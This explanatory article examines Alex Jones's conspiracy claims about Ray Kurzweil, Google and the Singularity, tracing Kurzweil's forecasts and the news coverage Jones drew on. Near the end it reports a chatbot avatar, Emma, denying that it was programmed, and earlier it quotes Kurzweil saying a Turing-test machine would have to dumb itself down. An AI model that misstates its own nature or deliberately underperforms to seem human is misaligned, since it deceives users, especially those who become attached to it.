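# Alex Jones's attacks on Ray Kurzweil, Google and the Singularity

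## Who Jones and Kurzweil are, and what the Singularity means

Alex Jones (born 1974) is an American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist who founded Infowars, a website and media company in Austin, Texas. Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor, author and futurist who joined Google in December 2012. Kurzweil forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He also forecasts that by about 2045, a time he calls the Singularity, people will merge with machine intelligence and change will become too fast to foresee. Jones has repeatedly attacked Kurzweil, Google and the Singularity as parts of a plan to make humans obsolete and build a machine god, an artificial intelligence (AI) for people to worship or obey.

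In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil traced the idea of the Singularity to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and I. J. Good in the 1960s. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term with a 1993 essay. Kurzweil added predicted dates and argued for them based on the falling price of computing.

### The argument from computing power

Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor, whose products include a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and an electronic music synthesiser. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed on the LifeArchitect.ai page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that he began tracking progress in computing to time the release of his inventions. By 1983, he said, he had noticed that computing power was growing exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor over equal periods of time.

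His measure is the number of calculations per second that one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In an interview on 12 March 2025, Kurzweil said this number had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939 (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). He was comparing the Zuse 2, an early German relay computer, with a recent Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar.

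Seventy-five quadrillion is roughly 2 to the power of 56, and 56 doublings in 86 years is about one every 18 months. At that pace, a sum that buys one unit of computing today will buy two units in 18 months, four in three years, 1,024 in fifteen years (ten doublings) and slightly more than a million in thirty (twenty doublings). Most of the gain comes in the last few doublings, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then steep. The machine-made transcript gives a starting value of 0.00007 calculations per second per dollar, which is ten times too high for a 75 quadrillion-fold rise. If that value is right and the ratio is wrong, the count falls to about 53 doublings, and the pace hardly changes.

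Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the latest part of this trend. Kurzweil's series runs through relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expects another technology to take over when progress in today's chips levels off. He calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns, because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Better software multiplies the gains from hardware.

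The physicist Paul Davies, who reviewed the 2005 book for *Nature*, objected that exponential growth never lasts. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil had already granted in the book that each single technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that growth across the whole succession of technologies is exponential. He also accepted a final physical limit but placed it far beyond what the Singularity would need. So far, 86 years of computing prices support his view on hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden argued that data about the brain may grow exponentially while understanding of it grows only at a steady rate. Computing prices cannot resolve that objection, and Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 that computing power alone would not produce intelligence.

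### From human-level AI to the Singularity

Human-level AI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the TWiT interview, Kurzweil described a stricter standard, a single system that matches the experts in every field, and he expects such a system by 2029.

He gives the same date for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor more than twenty years ago. He expected about five years of argument over whether a machine had passed, and by March 2025 he thought that period had begun. He noted that a judge could identify a machine that knew far more than any person, so to pass "it has to dumb itself down".

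Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect their brains directly to computers in the cloud and will be unable to tell whether an answer came from their own neurons or from the machine. His forecast is least developed on how this would happen. In an October 2024 podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he expected nanorobots to make the connection and to go well beyond Neuralink's implants, which let paralysed patients control a computer. Five months later he told TWiT's host, Leo Laporte, that most people would not need surgery, and suggested virtual reality as one route. When Laporte asked when people would get their AI implants, Kurzweil said he was not sure.

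Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 the merger will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold. He borrows the word "singularity" from physics, where an observer cannot see inside one, and argues that people today likewise cannot imagine being a million times smarter.

At the long-run rate of one doubling every 18 months, computing power would double about 13 times between 2025 and 2045, a roughly ten-thousandfold gain. The rest of a millionfold increase would have to come from software or a faster pace of hardware improvement. In Barcelona, Kurzweil cited a 50 per cent annual fall in the price of information technology. At that rate, the computing power a given sum buys would double every year and grow about a millionfold in 20 years. Kurzweil did not present the calculation this way, and it is far from obvious that a million times more computing would mean a million times more intelligence.

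When Diamandis asked whether AI that improves itself would set off an "intelligence explosion", Kurzweil said no, and predicted exponential growth that would be gradual at each step rather than a sudden leap. "It won't be us versus AI," he told Laporte, because the AI will be inside the people who use it. In Barcelona he warned that superpowers could use the technology to control people, though he remained optimistic overall.

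These forecasts belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Kurzweil predicts that by about 2032 medicine will add at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year a careful person lives, a threshold he calls longevity escape velocity. He concedes that this would not guarantee immortality, since people could still die in accidents. In the 2005 book he also forecast that the technology for mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, would exist by 2040. He expected most people to be uploaded gradually, as implants took over more of the brain's work, rather than in a single scan. He also wrote in the book that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, and he described leaving biology behind as a spiritual undertaking.

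### Whether the dates have moved

Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029 and set the Singularity at 2045. He repeated 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). When Laporte asked him in March 2025 whether he wanted to bring 2029 forward, he saw "no reason for me to adjust it". That month in Barcelona he called 2045 "a conservative estimate".

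Other people's expectations have changed more than Kurzweil's. In 1999 he first published his prediction that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He recalls that Stanford University then gathered several hundred AI experts to examine the prediction, and that most of them agreed machines would reach that level but thought it would take a hundred years.

Some of Kurzweil's intermediate predictions have held up less well. In 2005 he estimated the brain's capacity at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. In 2025 he gave a figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, at which $1,000 buys 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, a twentieth of the target. (He had weighed several estimates of the brain's capacity, and a lower one would narrow the gap.) He also expected scientists to reach machine intelligence by studying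 the brain, with nanorobots scanning it from the inside during the 2020s. The advances he pointed to in 2025 came instead from large language models, which learn mainly from huge quantities of text, but he kept the same date for human-level AI. By his own count, 86 per cent of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year.

### What Google hired Kurzweil to do

Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning, in which software improves by finding patterns in data, and on getting computers to process human language. He was not in charge of all of Google's engineering or of the company itself, whose chief executive at the time was its co-founder Larry Page.

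In their October 2024 podcast, Kurzweil and his friend Diamandis recalled how a business discussion with Page had led to Kurzweil's job at Google twelve years earlier. Diamandis introduced Kurzweil to Page, and Kurzweil asked Page to invest in Patterns, a company he had started two weeks before. Page did not want to make a venture investment and offered to buy the company outright. Diamandis remembered Page asking why anyone would want to do such work outside Google, which had so much computing power and data.

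By October 2024 Kurzweil's title at Google was "Principal Research AI Visionary". It sounds grander than director of engineering, but it describes a research role and doesn't mean he was in charge of Google's AI. Laporte still introduced him as Google's AI visionary in March 2025.

### Jones and Infowars

Jones began in the 1990s with a call-in show on public-access television in Austin and moved to local radio in 1996. After a station fired him, he broadcast from home over the internet, and those broadcasts grew into Infowars. He has hosted his main programme, *The Alex Jones Show*, since at least 2000. It drew around two million listeners a week in 2010. By then he had more than 60 employees, according to the Associated Press article *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026). Much of his income comes from selling dietary supplements and other goods to his audience.

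As a teenager, Jones read *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, in which Gary Allen, a writer from the far-right John Birch Society, alleged that bankers, not elected officials, controlled American politics. Jones has told versions of this story ever since, and it recurs in his broadcasts. He claims that a secret elite, whom he calls globalists, is working towards world government through staged terror attacks, manufactured economic crises and surveillance technology. He has used the story to explain the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he fits Kurzweil and Google into it too.

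Jones has a poor record of factual accuracy. He told his audience that the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School, where a gunman killed 20 children and six educators, was staged with "crisis actors". Relatives of the victims sued him for defamation and won, and he conceded under oath that the shooting had happened. In August 2026, a Texas appeals court cut one award from nearly $50 million to about $6 million. PBS News reported in *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones* (2026) that the ruling did not affect a separate $1.25 billion judgment in Connecticut.

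Because of the judgments, Jones went into bankruptcy in 2022 and lost Infowars, which he took off the air in April 2026. The satirical publication The Onion has been trying to take it over, and many people wrongly assume that it already has. A court-appointed receiver was supposed to take control of Infowars and license its name and material to The Onion, but lower courts blocked this while Jones appeals. The Texas Supreme Court declined to lift those orders, according to *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* (Law360). In July, *InfoWars is finally back, but not quite as you remember it* (St. Clair, 2026) wrongly described the matter as nearly settled. The Onion was still "fighting to buy the outlet" in mid-August, according to *The Onion's New InfoWars Is a Hotbed of Edgy Comedy* (Cobb, 2026).

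The Onion does have a parody, which it launched in July 2026 on its own website and on social media, with the comedian Tim Heidecker in Jones's place. St. Clair thought the first half-hour episode was close to something Jones might make himself. Anyone who finds an Infowars clip from that month or later therefore needs to check who made it.

Jones never stopped broadcasting. He moved to new websites, social media and streaming platforms, and in September 2026 Alex Jones Live's press release *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (2026) announced that he was going back to the Austin studio that had been Infowars's main home for more than 15 years. His older programmes are harder to find at their source because YouTube, Facebook, Apple and Spotify removed his material in August 2018. Much of what he said about Kurzweil and Google now survives in copies and machine-made transcripts.

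## What Jones accuses Kurzweil and Google of, step by step

In February 2017, Jones set out most of his case against Google in a long speech on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular interview podcast (episode 911). Listeners transcribed the speech and have reposted the text online ever since. Jones said that "the elites" were racing to build a breakaway civilisation, in which they would merge with machines and "break away from the failed species that is man". He said Google began in the late 1990s as a project to build an artificial intelligence out of the thoughts of billions of people connected through the internet. In his account, the finished machine would work as a crystal ball, letting its owners foresee what people would decide and then steer them, which would end individual free will.

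The full accusation contains five claims:

1. Kurzweil forecasts that people will merge with machines.
2. The forecast is really a plan.
3. Google is carrying out the plan.
4. The goal is a machine god.
5. The planners will discard ordinary humans.

Jones did not name Kurzweil in the 2017 speech, and he described a machine that predicts and manipulates people, not one they worship. The claims about Kurzweil's motives and about a god are reconstructed from Jones's wider story, and his exact wording on both has yet to be confirmed from a dated recording. His hostility to Kurzweil was familiar enough by September 2014 for the Australian satirists The Juice Media to put both men in a comic rap video, *RAP NEWS 28* (2014). The satirists wrote the video's "Alex Jones" lines, so those lines can't be quoted as his.

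### From a forecast to a plan

Kurzweil does openly forecast that people will merge with AI, and Jones can alarm an audience without exaggerating the forecast. Kurzweil gave his 2024 book the subtitle *When We Merge with AI* and discussed it on the public radio programme Science Friday. TheBlaze's *Google Futurist's Mind-Blowing Predictions About the Future of Technology* (2013) reports a blunter version from a New York conference in June 2013, where he said people would become increasingly non-biological until "the biological part is not important any more". He added that the machine part would understand the biological part so completely that losing the biological part would make no difference.

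To call the forecast a plan, Jones needs somebody who intends the outcome and has the means to produce it. Kurzweil forecasts the outcome, but he also advocates it and works toward it. He takes scores of pills a day in the hope of living to see it, according to a critic writing for Resilience, a website on energy and the environment. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University, an institute devoted to world-changing technologies, and he later joined Google to work on AI.

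Kurzweil doesn't control the trend he forecasts, however. The fall in computing prices began before he was born and continued through the work of rival companies in several countries. He complained to Fortune (2017) that many futurists borrow from science fiction and have no good method for predicting when things will happen. His own record looks like that of an outsider making estimates, since he was wrong about how engineers would reach machine intelligence, which a planner in charge of the outcome would have known.

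A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Forecasts can help bring about what they predict by attracting money and talented people. Chipmakers used Moore's law for years as a shared timetable, and each invested on the assumption that its competitors would keep to it. Kurzweil's dates may have encouraged some engineers and investors in the same way. That influence works publicly, through books and talks, and requires no secret agreement.

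### What Google set out to do

Jones is right that Google's interest in AI goes back almost to its founding in 1998. Larry Page said in a 2000 interview that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, a search engine that understood everything on the web and knew exactly what each user wanted. Google also learns from what its users type and click, so Jones's picture of a machine built from other people's thoughts has some basis.

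The rest of his account has no such support. Jones said the machine would be psychically connected to its users. He also said he had known about the project before it was declassified, but he cited only unnamed "good sources" and did not identify a declassified document. He turned the question-answering product Page had described into a system for ending free will, and he supplied that motive himself.

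Kurzweil's job at Google is weak evidence that the company is part of the supposed plan. He joined 14 years after Google started, and when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, his host introduced him as the head of a team at Google, which has many such teams. Demis Hassabis leads the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and his views are a better guide to Google's intentions than Kurzweil's job title.

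In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Hassabis backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). His support somewhat weakens Jones's accusation, because a company racing to complete a machine that would let it run the world has little reason to let its head of AI support a slowdown. But it is only modest evidence of good intentions, since it commits Google to little until governments or companies agree on binding terms, and a slowdown that applied to everybody would also hold back Google's competitors. Elon Musk has given a darker account of Page's attitude to machines replacing people, though Musk competes with Google.

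None of this would convince somebody who already believed in the plan. They would take Google's enthusiasm for AI as proof of it and Hassabis's caution as cover for it. Because the claim fits both kinds of behaviour, an investigator has no way to test it.

### Whether the goal is a god

The best evidence for the machine god accusation comes from Kurzweil himself. At the end of *Transcendent Man*, Barry Ptolemy's 2009 documentary about him, he answers the question of whether God exists with "Not yet."

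The line fits the view of evolution that Kurzweil had set out four years earlier in *The Singularity Is Near*, though on its own it sounds like a confession. He argued that technology would keep increasing the godlike qualities of knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love without ever making them unlimited. He expects people to merge with the growing intelligence, and he does not propose that anyone should worship a computer or take orders from one.

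Jones has still noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts offer much of what religions offer, including eternal life and the return of the dead. According to Adam Becker's sceptical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil intends to leave instructions in case he dies before 2029, telling robots to go through his belongings, scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him. He hopes to bring back his father as well. The Irish Times (2025) called the Singularity a "quasi-religious idea" and mentioned it alongside Musk's talk of a "digital God" and the word "godlike", used by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

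Hinton is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and his choice of word shows where the inference fails. People who call a technology godlike usually mean that it might become very powerful. They may be eager for it or frightened of it, but the word doesn't commit them to building something to worship. Google did not adopt Kurzweil's spiritual hopes by hiring him.

### Who would be left behind

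The claim that the elite will discard everyone else is the oldest part of Jones's story. He made it in his film *Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement*, which came out in November 2007, five years before Google hired Kurzweil. Nathan Southern, in his synopsis for the film database AllMovie, describes the film as an attempt to show that the world's governments are uniting to enslave humanity and murder 80 per cent of it. According to the film's publicity blurb, the elites will also use advanced technology to "live forever".

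In 2007, 80 per cent of the world's population was more than five billion people. The population has since grown by about one and a half billion, but Jones still tells the story. In autumn 2025 he told Tucker Carlson, in *Alex Jones Warns of the Globalist Death Cult*, that globalists planned to withdraw into small city-states with their medicine and technology and "fly above us", while everyone else, in much smaller numbers, lived off the land. He called this a "purposeful planned depopulation of the earth through slow starvation".

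Jones said that the plan was official policy and that he had read it. In the machine-made transcript he refers to "June of 21, June 2030", evidently a mishearing of Agenda 21 and Agenda 2030, two sets of United Nations goals for development and the environment. Both documents are public, and one of the main goals of Agenda 2030 is to end hunger, the opposite of what Jones told Carlson. He also cited the Great Reset, a set of proposals that the World Economic Forum launched in 2020 for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. In this passage he blamed the United Nations and the Forum and did not mention Google or Kurzweil; he can change whom he blames because he had decided on the outcome first.

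Jones accepts the technology itself. In an undated rant in The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan*, he demands it: "I want the advanced life extension!" He also wants to go into space, and says he will not let Satan steal what God promised. He agrees with Kurzweil that people could live far longer than they do now, but complains that someone is keeping the means from him.

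Kurzweil responds to the fear that AI will replace people by saying that people will have AI inside them. This leaves out anyone who cannot afford to merge with AI or refuses to.

Kurzweil addressed cost in a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, comparing brain enhancement to the mobile phone, which was expensive and worked badly at first but is now cheap, useful and used by most of the world's people. The comparison is fair on price, but his own arithmetic suggests that a gap in computing power could persist. Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year, and poorer people get each improvement five years after richer people do. Five doublings multiply computing power by 32, so the poorer group will always have a thirty-second as much as the richer one, even though both improve quickly. That gap hardly matters with phones, since an old phone still makes calls, but it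 would matter a great deal if the product were intelligence and the two groups were competing for jobs or political power.

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 people without brain implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversation with people who had them. He was not threatening anyone, but people are not very free to refuse implants if refusing means they can no longer follow what their neighbours are saying.

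Critics have made this objection without alleging a plot like Jones's. The writer for Resilience says the coming change will be for people who can afford it. A critic in Mises Wire, the online magazine of a libertarian institute, argues that enhancing a few people would widen the gulf between the elite and the majority, and that corporations or states would use the technology to predict and control everyone else. These critics could be right even if every engineer at Google meant well. Unequal access could seriously harm most people by leaving them poorer and weaker than an enhanced minority. Jones's claim also requires somebody to decide to kill the rest, and he has produced no evidence of such a decision.

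### Bill Joy and the Unabomber's "tiny elite"

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a famous essay in the April issue of *Wired*, which was out by mid-March, contains what looks like written proof of an extermination plan. The passage describes an elite that may decide to exterminate the mass of humanity. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. We still need a dated recording to confirm whether Jones himself has used the essay. The passage is worth tracing anyway, because it is about as close as a respectable publication has come to printing the plan he describes.

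Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage, not Joy. Kaczynski was a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *Washington Post* published his manifesto in September 1995, as James Woudhuysen recalls in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*. Kaczynski wanted a revolution against industrial society, and in this part of the manifesto he tried to show that the future would be intolerable even if technology worked perfectly.

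Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. People might then let the machines make all the decisions, and nobody could guess the result. Or people might keep control, but the large systems would belong to a "tiny elite", and the rest of humanity, no longer needed for work, would be "superfluous". He thought a ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until everyone else died out. An elite of soft-hearted liberals might instead act as "good shepherds", keeping people fed, occupied and psychologically adjusted, as contented and unfree as domestic animals.

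Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a challenge to his own optimism. He granted that industrialisation had done damage but rejected Kaczynski's remedy, arguing that there was too little nature left to return to and there were too many people. He did not name Kaczynski until the following page, so a reader who stopped early could easily mistake the words for Kurzweil's.

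In autumn 1998, Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. They met by chance in the hotel bar afterwards, and Kurzweil gave Joy part of the book's unpublished text. Joy was disturbed to find that he agreed with some of a passage in it before he learned that Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and wrote that he could easily have been the next target. Woudhuysen describes Joy's reference to the Unabomber as friendly, which is hard to reconcile with this condemnation.

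Joy quoted the passage as a public warning. He was most worried about technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered germs and microscopic robots, because a single mistake or attack could spread without limit. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. Kurzweil also wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but he replied in his 2005 book that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would do it.

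People began misusing the passage almost at once. In March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had already seized on it. Anyone who presents the passage as the elite's own plan has to leave out Kaczynski's name, the word "if" and every outcome except the worst. Kaczynski, who wrote in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water, had no inside knowledge of any elite.

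### The sceptics' quarrel with Kurzweil

Jones takes Kurzweil's technology more seriously than many of Kurzweil's critics do. The science journalist John Horgan argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision and was not about to happen. Neuroscientists do not know the neural code, the rules by which signals between brain cells become perceptions, memories and thoughts. Horgan's main argument was that without this code, nobody can copy a mind into a computer or add knowledge to a brain through an implant, however fast computers become.

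This is now a weaker objection to human-level AI, because language models gained their abilities without anyone deciphering the neural code. It still applies to mind uploading and to joining brains with computers. Becker's chapter gives an example of Kurzweil promising more than the evidence in those areas supports. He answered "Absolutely" when someone asked whether anybody in the audience would live for five hundred years.

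Horgan and Jones therefore cannot both be right. Horgan thinks nobody knows how to build what Kurzweil promises, but Jones's accusation depends on at least one of those promises, merging with machines, coming true. Otherwise the elites would have no way to leave the rest of humanity behind.

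## The news stories Jones and Infowars used

Between 2012 and 2014, Google hired Kurzweil and bought several AI and robotics companies, and many outlets besides Infowars covered both in alarming terms. The clearest documented case of Jones's show using this news is a February 2015 announcement of an interview with Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expects a world war over intelligent machines. By then, some other outlets had published more alarming coverage than the announcement.

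### How the headlines grew, 2012–14

In November 2012, a month before he joined Google, Kurzweil presented his forecast on the programme of Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who founded TheBlaze. TheBlaze (2012) called Kurzweil "ridiculously accurate" and quoted his prediction that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

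News of the hiring prompted jokes about killer robots. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Joins Google As Director of Engineering* quoted a description of Kurzweil's new job, which the person who posted it took to mean "quickening the singularity". A reader replied with one word, "SkyNet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. PhoneArena's *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close* made the same joke. Kurzweil's own statement, which Smith quoted in *Futurist Raymond Kurzweil joins Google*, was tamer and mentioned self-driving cars and phones that answer questions. Smith noted that Google had not yet commented.

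In June 2013 Kurzweil spoke at Global Futures 2045, a two-day congress in New York organised by the Russian multimillionaire Dmitry Itskov. According to *Mind uploading & digital immortality may be reality by 2045, futurists say* (2013), the event fell somewhere between science and science fiction, and its speakers ranged from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to swamis. Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds by 2045 made headlines. TheBlaze took its account from the Daily Mail and credited the Drudge Report, a popular page of news links, for the tip. (The line about the biological part of a person no longer being important came from a video promoting the congress and one of Kurzweil's books, not from the talk.)

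TheBlaze called Kurzweil a "Google futurist" but presented his claim as a prediction. On 22 June, NewsRescue's *Dying for Immortality* (2013) carried the words "Google Plans For Man To Be Replaced By Machine Soon". The text underneath described what a "Google expert" believed would become possible, not a plan.

Three months later, a Christian prophecy site ran the story. L A (2013), in *HUMAN MIND WILL BE COMPUTERIZED BY 2045, SAYS GOOGLE EXPERT*, claimed that the Illuminati, a secret society that conspiracy theorists believe runs the world, were planning digital immortality. The post was dated 19 September but still said Kurzweil had spoken "over the weekend", so the blogger had evidently copied an old report and added the claim about the Illuminati.

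Like Jones, both writers presented a forecast as a plan without needing new facts. One named Google as the planner and the other named the Illuminati, although the congress was Itskov's project and Kurzweil was describing what he thought technology would allow.

Jones's show was covering AI by this time. *Roman Yampolskiy, Ph.D* (2013), a biography of the computer scientist, lists the *Alex Jones Show* and German National Radio among the programmes that had reported on his research. Yampolskiy, who later became well known for warning about AI, had attended Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. The biography doesn't give the date or subject of the broadcast, so it doesn't show whether Jones mentioned Kurzweil or Google.

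Google's purchases gave the story more substance. The Observer's *Are the robots about to rise?* (2014) listed Boston Dynamics, known for its lifelike military robots; Nest, a smart thermostat maker, for $3.2 billion; the British AI company DeepMind, for £242 million; and several smaller robotics firms. Its reporter joked that Google was not Skynet, then added, "Or, maybe it is". A DeepMind investor had described Google's effort as "a Manhattan project of AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

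Two days later, TheBlaze (2014) drew on the same reporting and wrote that some of Kurzweil's "co-workers fear the worst". Its example was Dan Barry, who taught robotics at Singularity University. In The Observer's account, Barry was talking about military robots. He expected armies to make them autonomous once humans were too slow to keep up, and asked whether that would end in "Terminator". His worry was reasonable, especially after Google had bought Boston Dynamics. But TheBlaze put it straight after a description of computers overrunning the human intellect, which made his warning about weapons look like a colleague's opinion of the Singularity.

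In the September 2014 rap video by The Juice Media, Kurzweil appears "in full TED talk mode" and Jones returns from an earlier episode as a "dauntless info warrior". The credits thank one friend for lending Jones's megaphone and another for lending Kurzweil's keytar, a keyboard worn like a guitar. The makers, Giordano Nanni and Hugo Farrant, also included a warmongering general and a rapping AI, so Jones and Kurzweil were not the only targets.

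### Hugo de Garis on Jones's show, February 2015

The announcement invited listeners to a live interview with de Garis on "Thursday, Feb. 19". It survives in a blog repost, and its original author has not been identified. The year must be 2015, because 19 February has fallen on a Thursday only in 2015 and 2026 since Google hired Kurzweil, and the text describes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, as still warning about AI.

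De Garis ran the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China until he retired in 2010. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he was trying to build China's first artificial brain there, using supercomputers to evolve large numbers of small neural networks.

He forecasts a war between "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects, and "Terrans", who oppose building them because they want humans to remain the dominant species. He expects billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", because both sides would fight with twenty-first-century weapons.

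The announcement used Kurzweil and Google to make this war sound close. It said that Kurzweil's inventions and his job at Google had given the Singularity credibility among scientists, and that Google "seems to be following Kurzweil's vision of the future" because it was rapidly buying the most promising robotics and AI firms. It then moved to the fears of Hawking and Elon Musk, and finally to de Garis. It asked whether "a small tech elite" would turn on the rest of humanity.

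Google had bought the companies, and the word "seems" made the claim more careful than NewsRescue's headline. But the only evidence that Google was following Kurzweil was that it had hired him at around the same time. Kurzweil had told The Observer that his one-sentence job description was to help bring natural language understanding to Google. He wanted computers to read billions of pages and answer questions about them, which has little to do with buying a robot maker. Andy Rubin, who had previously run Google's Android phone software, led the robotics purchases and had left the company by the time of the announcement.

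The argument also omits that DeepMind agreed to the sale on the understanding that Google would set up an ethics board to consider the consequences of machine learning. A board that Google set up for itself was weak protection, but the sellers' demand for one is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google was quietly carrying out one man's vision.

De Garis was still a useful guest for Jones. He said that Cosmists would pursue their artilect gods with something like religious devotion, and he was drawn to building such machines himself despite his fears. Jones did not need to reinterpret his words, because de Garis was an AI researcher who openly discussed a machine god and the deaths of billions. However, he had worked at a Chinese university, and his forecast was not inside information about Google.

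De Garis's war also differs from Jones's plot in who kills whom. In his account, the Terrans, who defend ordinary humanity, would argue that killing a few million Cosmists was a lesser evil than risking billions of lives, so they might well strike first. He also does not expect an elite to survive and live forever. In 2022 he said on Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio show, that the war would probably end in human extinction, which would give an elite that believed him a strong reason to stop the project. Bayley, who interviewed him for Vice, summarised the forecast as the death of nearly everyone on earth, including de Garis's grandchildren.

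De Garis's two camps don't clearly fit Kurzweil's forecast, because Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. The conflict he expects is between groups of people who have all enhanced themselves with AI. Anyone who cites de Garis as evidence of Kurzweil's plans is combining two contradictory forecasts.

All of this concerns the publicity for the interview. It would take a recording to show what Jones said to de Garis and whether he repeated the claim about Google on air.

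### Later stories about gods and conscious machines

Later in 2015 Kurzweil told an audience at Singularity University that connecting the brain to the cloud would make people "more godlike", a remark that suited Jones's case better than anything in the announcement. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, made clear that Kurzweil was not speaking for Google. He was restating the spiritual view of evolution from his 2005 book, and one of his examples was thinking of something clever to say when he ran into Larry Page. The Irish Times was less careful in its headline for a similar forecast, *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*, which overstated his position at the company.

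No dated Infowars report on the "godlike" remark has surfaced, and the same is true of several later stories that would have suited Jones:

- In 2017 Solon (2017), in *Deus ex machina*, reported that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, had founded a religious non-profit to develop and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence".
- In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, a claim other researchers rejected, as Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reported.
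- In 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson that Page had wanted to build a "digital god".

Levandowski's church is the only one of these that literally involves worshipping a machine, and it was his own venture, not Google's. Lemoine's story did reach an audience close to Jones's when Beck discussed it on his radio programme, according to TheBlaze's *Did Google create a SENTIENT artificial intelligence?* Prater (2022), in *Google’s AI chatbot*, reported that Google suspended Lemoine and later fired him.

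### Jones argues with chatbots

By August 2024, Jones had released a special report in which he interviewed ChatGPT, the chatbot made by Google's competitor OpenAI. The hosts of *Knowledge Fight*, a podcast that critiques his broadcasts, devoted an episode to it. Their summary, in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Knowledge Fight*, calls the interview "confrontational" but doesn't quote it, so it is unclear whether Jones brought up Google or Kurzweil.

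More of his wording survives from 3 December 2026, when he posted clips of himself arguing with two video avatars, "Nora" and "Emma". Nuance Labs, a Seattle company that wants conversation with AI to feel human, made the avatars. By July his programme was running on The Alex Jones Network, according to Media Matters' *Nick Shirley says Alex Jones inspired him to make videos* (2026).

Luciano (2026) transcribed Jones's exchange with the avatar Nora in *Alex Jones Argues With AI, Which Promptly Hangs Up on Him*. Jones asked about the Barbary pirates and "white slavery". The pirates did enslave Europeans, mostly sailors captured at sea. The avatar called the question a set-up and declined to discuss it, which Jones took as proof that the enslavement of white people was a forbidden subject. He then compared the avatar to the light an anglerfish uses to lure smaller fish, and accused the company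 of preying on lonely men. The avatar ended the call while he was calling it a "T-800", the killer robot from *The Terminator*. Jones brought it back and kept arguing.

In the title of his post about the clip, Jones claimed victory over an "Evil AI Posing As A Woman To Feed On Lonely Men". *Alex Jones vs. AI fembot. Even the chatbot had enough* (Mark, 2026) reproduced a second post, in which Jones said that Emma had denied being programmed and asked whether it was claiming to be sentient. The complaint has some merit, because an avatar that looks human and denies being a program could mislead the people most likely to grow attached to it. But chatbots often produce false or contradictory statements about themselves, so Emma's answer is poor evidence of what its makers intended. Jones took that answer as a sign of deceit, relying on the same kind of evidence as Lemoine, who had taken LaMDA's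 statements about itself as a sign of an inner life.

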